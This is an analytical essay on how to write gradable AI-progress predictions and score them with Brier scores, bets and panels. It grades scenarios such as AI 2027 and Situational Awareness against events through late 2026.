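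The detail is still useful, because events can contradict a specific claim long before they settle the conclusion. Someone who predicted only "superintelligence by the end of 2027" would have given readers nothing to grade until then. But a count of hits and misses can mislead if many claims are about one subject. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions that the AI Futures Project graded for 2025 were about compute, so the project averaged them by category to keep compute from dominating the result.

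### What a gradable claim needs

A gradable claim needs a quantity, a threshold, a date, a source for the measurement, a judge, and a rule for ambiguous cases. Forecasters call these the resolution criteria and have to set them before anyone knows the result.

A single missing detail can change a prediction's grade. *2025 in AI predictions* (Taylor, 2025) quotes Julian Schrittwieser's prediction that models would be able to work autonomously for full eight-hour days by mid-2026, but the prediction doesn't specify a success rate. By METR's measurements, Claude Mythos Preview passed eight hours at a 50% success rate but not at 80%, so the grade depends on which rate is used.

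Taylor also quotes Dario Amodei's prediction from early 2025 that within three to six months AI would be writing "90 percent of the code". Amodei didn't specify whose code, or how to count it. Taylor graded the prediction false and rejected the number of lines as a relevant measure. At Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to the codebase in September 2026, a year after the deadline.

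Loose wording also makes grades less informative. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists 69 one-line predictions that the report has graded since 2018, with 33 hits, 23 misses and 13 partial hits. One partial hit was the prediction that deep learning would "continue to dominate the discussion", which the graders admitted they weren't sure how to evaluate. The full text of one open prediction for the coming year is "AGI 2027."

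A precise question can still fail if its source never publishes the answer. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, had AI agents write 1,499 questions, then hired an expert forecaster to resolve 100 of them by hand. The forecaster had to cancel three, one because a US government shutdown had stopped the data collection and two because the permitted sources didn't publish the figures. Metaculus has historically cancelled about 8% of its questions.

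In its mid-2025 section, AI 2027 describes coding and research agents as "beginning to transform their professions", a vague claim that needs a lot of work before it can be graded. The AI Futures Project judged the passage containing it "fairly accurate", citing annualized revenue of over $500 million from Anthropic's Claude Code. That revenue is good evidence that people pay for a coding agent, but not that programmers' jobs have changed, and it isn't evidence about researchers at all. Two people independently grading the following version of the coding claim should reach the same verdict.

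| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Quantity | The share of professional programmers in the United States who report that an AI agent wrote more than half of the code they submitted in their last full working week |
| Threshold | At least 20% |
| Date | Answers collected from 1 to 14 September 2025 |
| Source | A random-sample survey of at least 1,000 programmers by a polling company that both sides hire in advance |
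| Judge | A named person with no stake in the result, who rules only on disputes |
| Ambiguous cases | An agent edits files and runs code without approval at each step, so autocomplete doesn't count. The published percentage decides, whatever the margin of error. With fewer than 1,000 answers, the question is void |

With 1,000 answers, the margin of error around 20% is about 2.5 percentage points, so the rule for handling it could easily decide the result. The 20% threshold is also somewhat arbitrary, because "beginning" could mean 5% or 30%. The two sides could reduce this problem by asking about several thresholds. The new version would still lose some of the original meaning, since a profession can also change through pay and hiring, so whoever wrote the original sentence should accept the new version before the survey starts.

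Even when a prediction is carefully worded, people can disagree about whether it came true. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) checks a prediction that AI could make a passable two-hour visual novel from a one-paragraph prompt. Two AI models judged that this had probably come true early, citing games on sale that were advertised by their makers as almost entirely AI-made. The writer suspected that people had guided most of those games with far more than one paragraph. Testers could settle this by giving a model only the paragraph, with no further help, and having players rate the result against a fixed list of cheap games.

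### Claims that separate the rival views

A claim can be gradable without helping anyone choose between short and long timelines. AI 2027 described a company training its model to follow a written list of goals and rules. The AI Futures Project concedes that this was already true at publication and calls it "an easy one". The State of AI Report predicted that no self-driving car company would drive more than 15 million miles in 2019. Waymo, the highest on its list, drove 1.45 million, so the prediction would still have been correct with a threshold nearly ten times lower.

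Scott Alexander had hoped that AI 2027 would be concrete enough to make critics write their own version, and Lunt did. Supporters of short timelines could also accept some of Lunt's predictions for the end of 2027, such as that the market for AI companions will at least double and that agents will stay on task for much longer. But Lunt rejects AI 2027's prediction that by July 2027 people will be able to make games of 2025 quality in a month. If one side gives that prediction a 60% chance and the other gives it 5%, the result should change someone's mind.

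The claim would still need grading criteria. The two sides could agree on a maximum team size and budget, choose ten commercial games from 2025 for comparison, and ask players to rate all the games without knowing how long each took to make.

Benchmark scores often separate the two views less well than people expect. In the 2025 survey described below, people who expected AI to outperform humans at every task by 2030 predicted benchmark results about as accurately as those who expected it later. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* offers a reason why people with different timelines might agree on benchmarks. Some people may have long timelines because they expect slow progress on benchmarks, and others because they think high scores will matter less than others think. Someone in the second group might predict the same scores as Lifland but disagree with him about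 almost everything else. Measuring AI's effect on research or on real projects would test that disagreement more directly.

### Scoring a probability

Forecasters rarely claim certainty, so a good scoring rule has to take their probabilities into account. The most common one for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score,

(*q* − *o*)²,

where *q* is the forecast and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Khoja, in *AI and Its Consequences*, gives a 90% chance that by the end of March 2027 AI agents will succeed at least half the time on software tasks that take people eight hours or more. METR's results for Claude Mythos Preview already satisfy that, so the forecast scores (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01. If the claim had failed, the same forecast would have scored 0.81. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

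The Brier score is "proper", meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they actually believe. If the true chance is *p*, the expected score is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

The first part is unavoidable, and the second is the penalty for reporting anything other than *p*. Someone who believes the chance is 70% expects a score of 0.21 for saying 70% and 0.30 for claiming certainty. If the rule used the distance between forecast and outcome without squaring it, the expected scores would be 0.42 for saying 70% and 0.30 for claiming certainty, so forecasters could improve their expected score by exaggerating.

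One result can't show which forecaster is better. Bosse and colleagues point out that telling a good 70% forecast from a worse 60% one takes many questions. If the true chance is 70% each time, the better forecaster's Brier score is better by an average of 0.01 per question, with a standard deviation of about 0.09. It takes roughly 340 independent questions for the average gain to be twice its standard error. AI 2027 doesn't contain that many gradable claims, and the ones it does contain aren't independent.

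A scenario has no Brier score until someone attaches probabilities to it. AI 2027 puts the superhuman coder in March 2027. Treating that date as a 100% forecast would be unfair, because the scenario would get the worst possible score if the coder is late, even though its authors' medians were later. Choosing a lower percentage for them after the event would be just as unfair.

Giving probabilities for several deadlines solves the problem. In August 2026 Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that an Automated Coder would arrive by November 2027. Drawing a straight line between Lifland's published dates puts his probability for the same deadline at about 16%. Ignoring the condition that companies go as fast as they can, the two forecasts would score as follows.

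| Forecaster | Chance given | Score if it arrives by then | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Lifland | 16% | 0.71 | 0.03 |

Kokotajlo gives the Automated Coder a 50% chance of arriving by his median date, so he gets the same score whether or not it does, and a median alone isn't enough to grade a forecaster. Kokotajlo's 10% chance of arrival by January 2027 is a better test, because it would score 0.81 if the Automated Coder arrived by then and 0.01 if it didn't.

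### Surveys, panels and bets

*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey that turned part of the short-timelines debate into questions that could be graded. The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and 421 people answered at least some of it. They predicted year-end scores on five benchmarks, whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of four kinds of risk, the combined revenue of three AI companies, and how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem.

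The organisers fixed many details in advance. The question on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, counted only the original 40 in case more were added. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, a model got one attempt at each, because programmers can't usually submit five answers and keep the best. But some of the starting figures that respondents saw were out of date. The survey listed the best Cybench score as 35% when a government institute had already measured 45%, and its revenue figure of $4.7 billion used OpenAI's number from August. According to Epoch AI, the companies' revenue had reached about $6.4 billion by December.

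Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. If they judged their uncertainty well, about 80% of these ranges would contain it, but for revenue only 58% did. The sample was also unusual. Most respondents came through the organisers' newsletter and posts on X, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. The survey is therefore a better test of people with fairly short timelines than of AI experts in general.

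AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* announced a second survey, which closed on 25 January 2026. One question concerns how fast METR's time horizon doubles, and the prediction market page *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* on Manifold reproduces the rules. The calculation fits a straight line to the logarithm of the time horizons over the 12 months before the latest record, using only models that set a record when they came out. If METR replaces its tasks with a comparable set, the new set counts. The judge can adjust or disqualify scores if a model saw the tasks in training. Running an AI may not cost more than hiring a human.

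Lifland has a conflict of interest because he makes the final decision and also co-wrote AI 2027. For the 2025 survey, he kept his own forecasts anonymous on the leaderboard because he was deciding the results and choosing the scoring method. That prevents him from publicly boosting his own rank, but an outside judge would be better, at least for questions where the rules leave room for discretion.

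The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel that can show how opinions change. *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* gives its membership as more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters, who have strong records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The institute asks panelists when more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists, so the panel itself is the judge. The definition of AGI also requires that it cost at most five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.

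Settling a question by vote avoids the need to write a perfect test, but people can misread a forecast of the vote as a forecast of the event. Commenters on *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the panel's launch post, raised this problem with a question on how fast AI would progress by 2030. Panelists had predicted what share of their colleagues would later choose each scenario, but the Institute had reported the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios. It then corrected the wording. Suppose a panelist gives rapid progress a 10% chance, and expects 70% of the panel to vote "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. The panelist's best estimate of the vote is then 0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 20%, or 25%, although their probability of rapid progress is only 10%.

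*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to find early questions whose answers would change people's minds. The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and asked which earlier events would move their estimates. They turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight forecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how likely they would think extinction was if the event did or didn't happen.

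The value of a question depends on both estimates. A simple version of the calculation uses the expected improvement in the Brier score, which is

*c*(1 − *c*)(*b*₁ − *b*₀)²,

where *c* is the chance that the early event happens, *b*₁ is the forecaster's belief about the final outcome if it does, and *b*₀ is that belief if it doesn't. The invented examples below concern someone who gives a Superhuman AI Researcher a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2028.

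| Early event in 2027 | Chance | Belief if it happens | Belief if it doesn't | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An outside trial finds that AI makes a leading company's engineers five times as fast | 50% | 45% | 15% | 0.0225 |
| A leading company dismisses all its engineers | 2% | 90% | 29% | 0.0073 |
| A new model sets a record on a coding benchmark | 97% | 30.5% | 14% | 0.0008 |

The mass dismissal would be by far the strongest evidence, but it is too unlikely to be worth waiting for. A new record is almost certain and would hardly change anyone's mind.

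By the Institute's own measure, its questions that resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms, but the best question in the comparison reached only about 6% of the maximum possible value. There were also only eight forecasters, and a question that is informative about extinction may not be informative about when powerful AI arrives. The method would still suit the dispute over 2027 well, and asking fewer questions per interview would make it much cheaper. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) applies the idea in public by pairing the extinction question with four of the most informative early events.

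Bets add a cost for being wrong. The best-known one about 2027 is between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI. Their *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, including a test of reading comprehension, and leaves the verdict to a panel of judges. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If not, Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses.

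On money alone, Brundage should accept those terms only if he thinks he has at least a 91% chance of winning, because 20,000/22,000 is 0.91. In an early 2025 copy of Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 forecasters gave him a 17% chance. The single threshold also loses information, because Marcus wins whether AI completes seven tasks or none, and those results would suggest very different things about AI. Publishing a verdict on each task would fix this without changing who pays.

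### When the measure fails before the date

SWE-bench Verified was a natural choice for a forecast in early 2025. AI 2027 predicted a score of 85% by the middle of that year, and the median respondent in the 2025 survey predicted 88% by the end. In its review of the survey, Epoch AI doubted that faulty problems had capped scores at around 80%, because separate analyses had put the error rate at 5% to 10%. An audit that OpenAI published in February 2026 suggests a higher rate. According to The Decoder's article *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions.

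That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set. A model that wrote only correct code could therefore score as low as 84%, below both forecasts. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which could raise their scores. Forecasters can agree that if an audit finds more than, say, 5% of the tasks faulty, the judge will remove them and recalculate the score. Using new tasks that the developers have never seen would prevent earlier exposure from inflating scores.

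Benchmarks and companies' risk categories can also change while people are forecasting them. According to Epoch AI, a July 2025 update to OSWorld changed most of its tasks, and about a tenth of the tasks rely on live web pages, which makes old and new scores hard to compare. OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of tracked risks in April 2025, so nobody could resolve the survey's question about it. Naming a fixed version of a benchmark keeps scores comparable, as the Cybench rule did. A question about a company's risk rating should describe the ability itself and name someone else to judge it if the company drops the category.

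FrontierMath failed in a different way. On its hardest level, Tier 4, the best model solved about 5% of the problems at launch in July 2025. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected version of the benchmark, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. By September, GPT-6 Astra had solved 42 of the 43 problems left in Tier 4, and soon afterwards it solved the last. Epoch then declared the level saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

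Once models get full marks on a benchmark, its scores can't show whether progress is steady or accelerating. It helps to ask when models will first reach 50%, instead of what they will score on a given day, because that date is informative even if they reach full marks a month later. For longer forecasts, a combined index such as Epoch's can replace old benchmarks with harder ones, but this can change what the scores mean. Under the rules of Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?*, the judge uses Epoch's latest scores, rescales them if their meaning has changed, and declares the question ambiguous if no fair comparison is possible.

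METR also had too few long tasks to reliably answer questions about much longer time horizons. If a question accepts a successor set of tasks, as the one in the 2026 survey does, it can still be graded if METR builds longer tasks in time. The judge also needs a rule for uncertain results. The judge could resolve the question as yes if the whole confidence interval is above the threshold, resolve it as no if the whole interval is below, and otherwise wait for a better measurement. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 began at 5 hours and included 8, so this rule couldn't settle whether the model had reached 8 hours.

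Private measurements are the hardest to replace. The research multiplier is the most important number in AI 2027, and only the AI companies have the data to estimate it well. Outsiders can use substitutes such as revenue, but these can rise even when the multiplier doesn't.

A company could let an outside evaluator answer one agreed question, such as whether AI at least doubled the speed of the company's research in the first half of 2027. A yes or no would reveal very little about its methods. The company could also publish a hash of the underlying data at the time. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone edits the file. If the company released the data two years later, when the secrets had lost their value, anyone could recalculate the hash and confirm that the company hadn't altered the figures.

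## How the scenarios have scored so far

Readers can now check most of what AI 2027 predicted for 2025 and 2026. The AI Futures Project grades the scenario mainly by how fast real AI is moving along the path it describes, because counting only hits and misses would give a prediction that came true a month late the same mark as one that never came true.

### The pace multiplier

A pace multiplier of 1 means that reality is on the story's schedule, and 0.5 means that it is moving half as fast. For each indicator, such as a company's revenue, the grader takes a value that reality has reached and looks up when the story reached it. Both times start in April 2025:

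pace = (time the story took to reach the value) / (time reality took to reach it).

OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when Kokotajlo and colleagues published the scenario on 3 April 2025. The scenario's valuations reach $500 billion in June 2025, but OpenAI's did not reach that level until October. The rise took about six months instead of two, so it happened at 0.33 times the predicted pace. This result depends on which day in June is used, and 30 June would give 0.48. Lifland told Second Thoughts that the project had graded valuation at 44%, which fits a date of about 22 June.

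Dividing the story's intervals by the pace multiplier gives new dates for its later events. In the story, AI's own research begins to drive events in January 2027, 21 months after April 2025. Those 21 months become about 32 at a pace of 0.65 and 28 at 0.75.

| Event | In the story | At 0.65 | At 0.75 | At 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-2 triples the pace of algorithmic progress | January 2027 | December 2027 | August 2027 | March 2027 |
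| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | March 2028 | October 2027 | May 2027 |
| AI surpasses the best humans at all AI research | August 2027 | November 2028 | May 2028 | November 2027 |
| Superintelligence | December 2027 | May 2029 | October 2028 | March 2028 |

In February 2026, AI Futures Project stretched the timeline in the same way, using a pace of 65%, which put the takeoff between late 2027 and mid-2029. It then moved that range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because it expected training compute and the number of researchers to grow more slowly.

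AI 2027's authors expected a pace below 1. Scott Alexander told readers of Astral Codex Ten to think of the story as a fast case, and the authors' median dates for the superhuman coder ranged from 2028 to 2030. Arrival in mid-2028 would mean an average pace of 0.59, and arrival in mid-2030 would mean 0.37. A pace of 0.65 is therefore slower than the story, but about as fast as the authors with the earliest medians expected and much faster than those with the latest medians expected.

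The table assumes that events will keep running slower than the scenario by the same proportion, but they could instead stay behind by the same number of months. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), a reader's review after six months, found that the predictions for August 2025 had come true in September, and called them late by "weeks, not months". Commenters pointed out that August was only about four months after publication. If four months of predicted progress took five, the pace was 0.8, which would move predictions for January 2027 to June. A fixed delay of one month would move them only to February.

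Later grades can help decide between the two. If reality is three months behind after nine months, the pace is 0.67. If it is still three months behind after 21 months, the pace has risen to 0.86, even though the gap hasn't narrowed.

### The authors' grades for 2025

The table shows the main results of the project's February 2026 grading. (The project calls the research multiplier AI software R&D uplift.)

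| Indicator | Story | Reality | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | Far behind |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly ahead |
| Valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 | 0.44 |
| 80% time horizon | Depends on the curve | – | 1.04 or 0.66 |
| Research multiplier | – | – | 0.17 |
| Compute | – | – | Mostly on pace |

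The SWE-bench grade is poor because the scenario started from 72%. The actual score rose 2.5 points from there, not the predicted 13, and at a steady rate the scenario would have gained those 2.5 points in a fifth of the time. According to Lifland, the project gave revenue and valuation a combined grade of 80%. If that is a simple average, revenue alone grew at about 1.16 times the predicted pace.

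The time-horizon grade is 0.66 when measured against the mistaken line in the published graph and 1.04 against a central run of the project's model. A grader who fixes the resolution criteria in advance would have to use the published line, because the authors hadn't shown the other curve. The central run is a better guide to whether their reasoning was sound.

The grade of 0.17 for the research multiplier is easy to misread. Second Thoughts first took it to mean that AI was giving researchers only 17% of the predicted speed-up. It actually means that the multiplier in February 2026 was where the story had put it less than two months after the start, in late May 2025. (Lifland's correction described the pace as "17% slower", but that would be a multiplier of 0.83.)

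Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that most of this shortfall existed on the first day. They wrote the scenario before METR published its trial in which AI slowed down experienced developers, so their starting estimate was too high. Kokotajlo said that the multiplier had since grown about as fast as they expected, but from a lower starting point. AI Futures Project called the resulting grade "arguably" too harsh.

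The forecast depends heavily on whether events are moving at a slower pace than the scenario or running behind it by a fixed delay. At a constant 0.17 times the scenario's pace, the superhuman coder would arrive in 2036. With a fixed delay of about eight months, it would arrive in November 2027. The pace multiplier works well for an indicator with a known starting point, such as a valuation, but badly for one whose starting point was a guess.

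The overall figure also depends on how the project averages the grades. Averaging by category gave 58% to 66%, which the project summarised as roughly 65%. Averaging all 15 predictions separately gave a higher mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because seven of them concerned compute. If those seven averaged 100% of the predicted pace, the other eight averaged only 53%. The project preferred the category average, although it was lower.

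A rough reconstruction shows how much one grade can change the average. If five equally weighted categories have paces of 1 for compute, 0.8 for money, 1.04 for time horizons, 0.17 for the research multiplier and 0.2 for SWE-bench, the average is 0.64. Using the published line for time horizons lowers it to 0.57, while leaving out SWE-bench raises it to 0.75. The project's own categories may differ, but any average of so few numbers will be about this sensitive.

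### From 65% to five months ahead

The project raised its overall figure to about 75% in July 2026. In August, AI Futures Project gave a range of roughly 70% to 90%, depending on the metrics and the method of averaging. Kokotajlo used 75%, which put an Automated Coder in mid-2027. (That is earlier than the table's date for the superhuman coder because an Automated Coder is less demanding.)

Some of the rise may come from a change in what the project graded. It dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the poor SWE-bench result, and the compute predictions for late 2025. It also left out the leading Chinese company's compute, for lack of data. Dropping old predictions is reasonable for measuring how fast AI is moving now, but the February and August figures aren't directly comparable as a result. A fixed delay could explain the rest, since being three months behind would be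 a pace of 0.67 at the end of 2025 and 0.81 in August 2026.

A rough estimate for time horizons gives a similar figure. The method behind the story's March 2027 date puts the 80% horizon at 10 hours in May 2026. GPT-6 Astra reached an estimated 10 hours in September, so progress projected to take 13.5 months took 17, which is 0.79 times the projected pace.

The project judged the story's account of early 2026, titled "Coding Automation", very accurate. The part on mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", was less accurate. China had apparently not merged its companies' AI projects or given them heavy priority in acquiring chips. The best Chinese models were about four months behind by Epoch's index, close to the six months in the story. In the story, the leading company was secure against major criminal hacking groups by then, but the project doubted that Anthropic or OpenAI could protect themselves even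 from current AI agents.

The worst numerical miss was on public concern about AI, which did not increase in the survey the project had chosen. The authors wondered whether they should have picked a better measure, since AI seemed much more prominent than a year earlier. They may be right, but people tend to look for a better measure only after a prediction fails. A fair grader would still count the miss and use the new measure for the next forecast.

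In November the most important indicator, the speed-up from AI, suddenly moved ahead of the others. Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's report on Anthropic that AI was producing a 1.7-fold speed-up, which they described as five months ahead of AI 2027.

The story's research multiplier excludes progress from additional chips, which is normally about half of the total, so it has to be converted before the two can be compared. An overall speed-up of 1.7 requires a research multiplier of 2.4. The story's multiplier is 1.9 at the end of 2026 and 3 in January 2027. By this conversion, reality in early November was about two months ahead of the story.

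The lead would be five months if Anthropic had already reached the 1.7-fold pace by August, or if better software accounted for less than a quarter of normal progress. In the second case, the story would not reach an overall speed-up of 1.7 until its multiplier passed 4 in the spring of 2027. The next table applies the simple conversion to the range that METR would not find surprising, again attributing 80% of the extra pace to AI.

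| Total acceleration | Part due to AI | Research multiplier needed | Date in the story | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.5 | Early 2026 | About 0.5 |
| 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.4 | Around the start of January 2027 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 4.2 | March 2027 | 1.2 |

The same report is therefore compatible with reality being nine months behind the story or four months ahead. The central estimate also implies a surprising jump. In February the project placed the real multiplier at the story's May 2025 level. If the multiplier reached the story's January 2027 level by November, it advanced about 19 months along the story's timeline in nine months. AI's contribution may have grown that fast, or the February estimate may have been too low or the November one too high.

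### Ahead on one measure, behind on others

AI can speed up research more than its other scores suggest, because people can use an unreliable agent productively. OpenAI's agents still fail at most of its two-to-four-hour research tasks when they work alone. But when the company asked researchers what they would trade to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. A team that would accept this trade believes agents make its members at least 1/0.6, or 1.67, times as productive. The median researcher's agents used $2,400 worth of computing a day in October at public prices.

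These are opinions about a hypothetical trade, and they concern productivity rather than the pace of AI progress. But they show why AI that scores low on working alone may still be good at helping people. Results on benchmarks of autonomous work could be behind the scenario's timeline while research is ahead of it.

Another reason is that the indicators cover different companies and models. The acceleration estimate concerns only Anthropic and includes its unreleased models, while benchmarks and time horizons mostly cover models sold to the public. Anthropic may be further along than the rest of the industry.

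The estimate also doesn't establish that AI caused all the extra speed attributed to it. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano suggesting that much of the speed-up may have come from inputs such as spending rising faster, though the analysis doesn't settle AI's share. If spending was the main cause, the indicator would look ahead of the scenario without the feedback that the scenario describes.

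The measures also have to match. The story's time-horizon curve is for METR's benchmark tasks, so Naam's estimate of 16 minutes for OpenAI's own work can't go into the same average. The curve starts at 30 minutes, so using his figure would wrongly give a pace of zero.

The research multiplier deserves more weight than any other indicator in a judgement about 2027, because everything after January 2027 in the story depends on it. It is also the indicator that outsiders can measure least well. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks that the forecasters moved in the right direction after METR's report but worries that some people are overreacting to it. The report is strong evidence that AI 2027's forecast of AI's help with research was not absurdly fast, but much weaker evidence for an exact lead of five months.

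### Other people's grades

Outside graders don't have their reputations at stake in the scenario, but their grades still depend on the choices they make. The discussion of *Checking in on AI-2027* produced very different grades for progress on SWE-bench. The post counted Claude Sonnet 4.5's September 2025 score of 82%, which the model achieved by making several attempts in parallel and selecting one. A commenter doubted that such scores should count, since the extra attempts cost more. Even if they did count, he argued, the score had risen by two points a month instead of the predicted three, or 0.67 times the predicted pace. He added that the score had risen only 1.8 points in the latest four months, and that extending that rate gave a pace of less than 0.4.

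OSWorld, the test of basic computer tasks, caused a similar dispute. The story predicted a score of 65% by mid-2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 62% in September on a revised version. The post's author considered the two versions equivalent, because humans score about 70% on both and some models scored higher on the revised one and others lower. The commenter estimated that the best score on the original was about 56%. In early October, a system that ran GPT-5 ten times and chose among the results reached 70% on the revised version.

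An independent tracker follows 53 predictions, which cover far more of the story. AI agents gather the evidence, and the tracker's author approves each change of status. The results after about a year were as follows.

| Status | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
| Behind | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

The first three rows make up 51% of all the predictions and 87% of those with a clear status (excluding the "emerging" and untestable ones). Neither figure measures the pace of progress, which the AI Futures Project's 65% does, so the 51% can't confirm or contradict the 65%.

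The tracker also notes that dangers were arriving before the general abilities expected to produce them. Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown software flaws in the spring of 2026, while the story gives comparable hacking ability to Agent-2 in early 2027. Hacking ability has therefore advanced at about 1.75 times the story's pace. A single multiplier for all abilities hides such differences, which matter to anyone preparing for a particular danger.

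Second Thoughts objected that benchmark scores and datacentre construction, which helped produce the 65%, are poor measures of real-world ability. Kokotajlo answered that revenue is closely related to real-world ability, and that the leading companies' revenue had since exceeded the story's forecast. In the story, the leading company's annualised revenue reaches $55 billion in 2026. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year, so it passed $55 billion no later than the summer. If the story's figure was for December, the pace is at least 1.25 times the story's.

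### The scorecards of Situational Awareness

At least three people have publicly graded Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay. In June 2025, one audited his sums of orders of magnitude. In March 2026, another had Claude check the essay's main claims and used Gemini to look for errors. The clearest miss was AI revenue, which Aschenbrenner expected to reach about $100 billion a year by mid-2026. The most generous count was $60 billion. In mid-2026, a third person graded eight claims, also with a lot of help from Claude.

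| Claim | Grade in mid-2026 |
|---|---|
| Models outpace college graduates in knowledge work by 2025 or 2026 | On track |
| Effective compute grows tenfold a year | On track |
| Investment heads towards a trillion dollars | On track, ahead of projections |
| Open models fade, giving America a lasting advantage | Wrong |
| AGI by 2027 | Open |
| A government AGI project by 2027 or 2028 | Open |
| An intelligence explosion between 2027 and 2029 | Too early |
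| Superintelligence and a decisive advantage in the 2030s | Too early |

Some of these grades look generous. The first is based entirely on benchmark scores, but when Epoch AI tried leading models on its own work in late 2026, none met the standard it expects of an employee. The second is based on the audit from June 2025. The AI Futures Project guessed that no company had done a training run much larger than GPT-4.5's by early 2026, so growth in training compute may have stalled for a year without outsiders knowing.

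The verdict on open models may be too harsh. The grader reasoned that open models had not faded, because they were only three to six months behind the best private models and far cheaper. A commenter replied that the gap was still large and that investors clearly believed private models had an advantage. The grader conceded that the margin was not huge but kept the verdict, because Aschenbrenner's argument for guarding AI secrets depends on the advantage lasting. He said he would reopen the question if the gap exceeded 18 months for two generations of models. The AI Futures Project's February post sets no such conditions for its grades.

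Aschenbrenner's revenue prediction shows how much a pace multiplier can add to a verdict. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue passed $100 billion a year around August 2026. If he meant combined revenue, it took 26 months to reach the level he expected in 24, a pace of 0.92, so the "clearest miss" was about two months late. If he meant a single company, his prediction has still not come true, because the largest estimate for either is about $70 billion.

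### The record of What 2026 looks like

Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario is the main reason many people took AI 2027 seriously. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) refers to his "eerie accuracy" from 2021 to 2025, though Alexander, who wrote that, also co-wrote AI 2027. This table grades some of the 2021 scenario's main predictions individually.

| Prediction | What happened | Grade |
|---|---|---|
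| Models that also learn from images replace GPT-3 in 2022 | OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 | Slightly late |
| The United States and China fight over chips with export controls | America restricted chip exports to China in October 2022 | Right |
| Hype peaks in 2023 and falls in 2024 | The leading AI companies' revenue more than tripled in 2024 | Probably wrong, but vague |
| By 2025 developers care more about running models for longer than about size | OpenAI turned to reasoning models and trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 | Right |
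| AI becomes an effective tool of propaganda | Kokotajlo has acknowledged that it has been less effective than feared | Wrong so far |
| In 2026 assistants do many kinds of paid work, without faster economic growth | The two leading companies earn about $140 billion a year, and growth is ordinary | Right |

This is a good record for a story written more than a year before ChatGPT. It also correctly predicted that models would have trouble acting on their own and producing new ideas, and that investors would put a lot of money into products that didn't quite work. But its dates are too loose to give a useful pace multiplier. GPT-4 came 19 months after the story, so the pace is below 0.3 if the story's "2022" means January and 0.9 if it means December.

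The predictions were also less daring than they look now. Kokotajlo recalls that people he knew at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2021 thought the predictions seemed about right. He was among the few people paying attention to language models, and he mostly extended the trends he saw. That takes skill, but it gives him less of an advantage now that so many people follow AI.

More importantly, the 2021 story ended before any intelligence explosion. Kokotajlo considers AI 2027 more speculative because it covers what happens after AI starts to automate research. His record is therefore a good reason to trust the first half of AI 2027 but only a weak reason to trust the second.

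### Sceptics and optimists

Taylor collected short predictions from many people and graded those that had come due by the end of 2025. Most overestimated progress. As Taylor notes, people who expect dramatic change soon are the most likely to make near-term predictions, so the sample was bound to lean toward predictions of fast progress.

Gary Marcus did well in predicting that by the end of 2025 no system would solve more than four of the ten tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage. Taylor judged that AI could perhaps do one. Elon Musk's prediction that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025 was mostly false, as was a forecast that AI would score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. The best score was 37.2%.

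In 2024 Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None did, so the forecast has a Brier score of 0.36, worse than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast. In November 2026 Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems. McLau had the wrong company and was about a year early, but it would have been a larger mistake to conclude from the failed forecast that such proofs were decades away.

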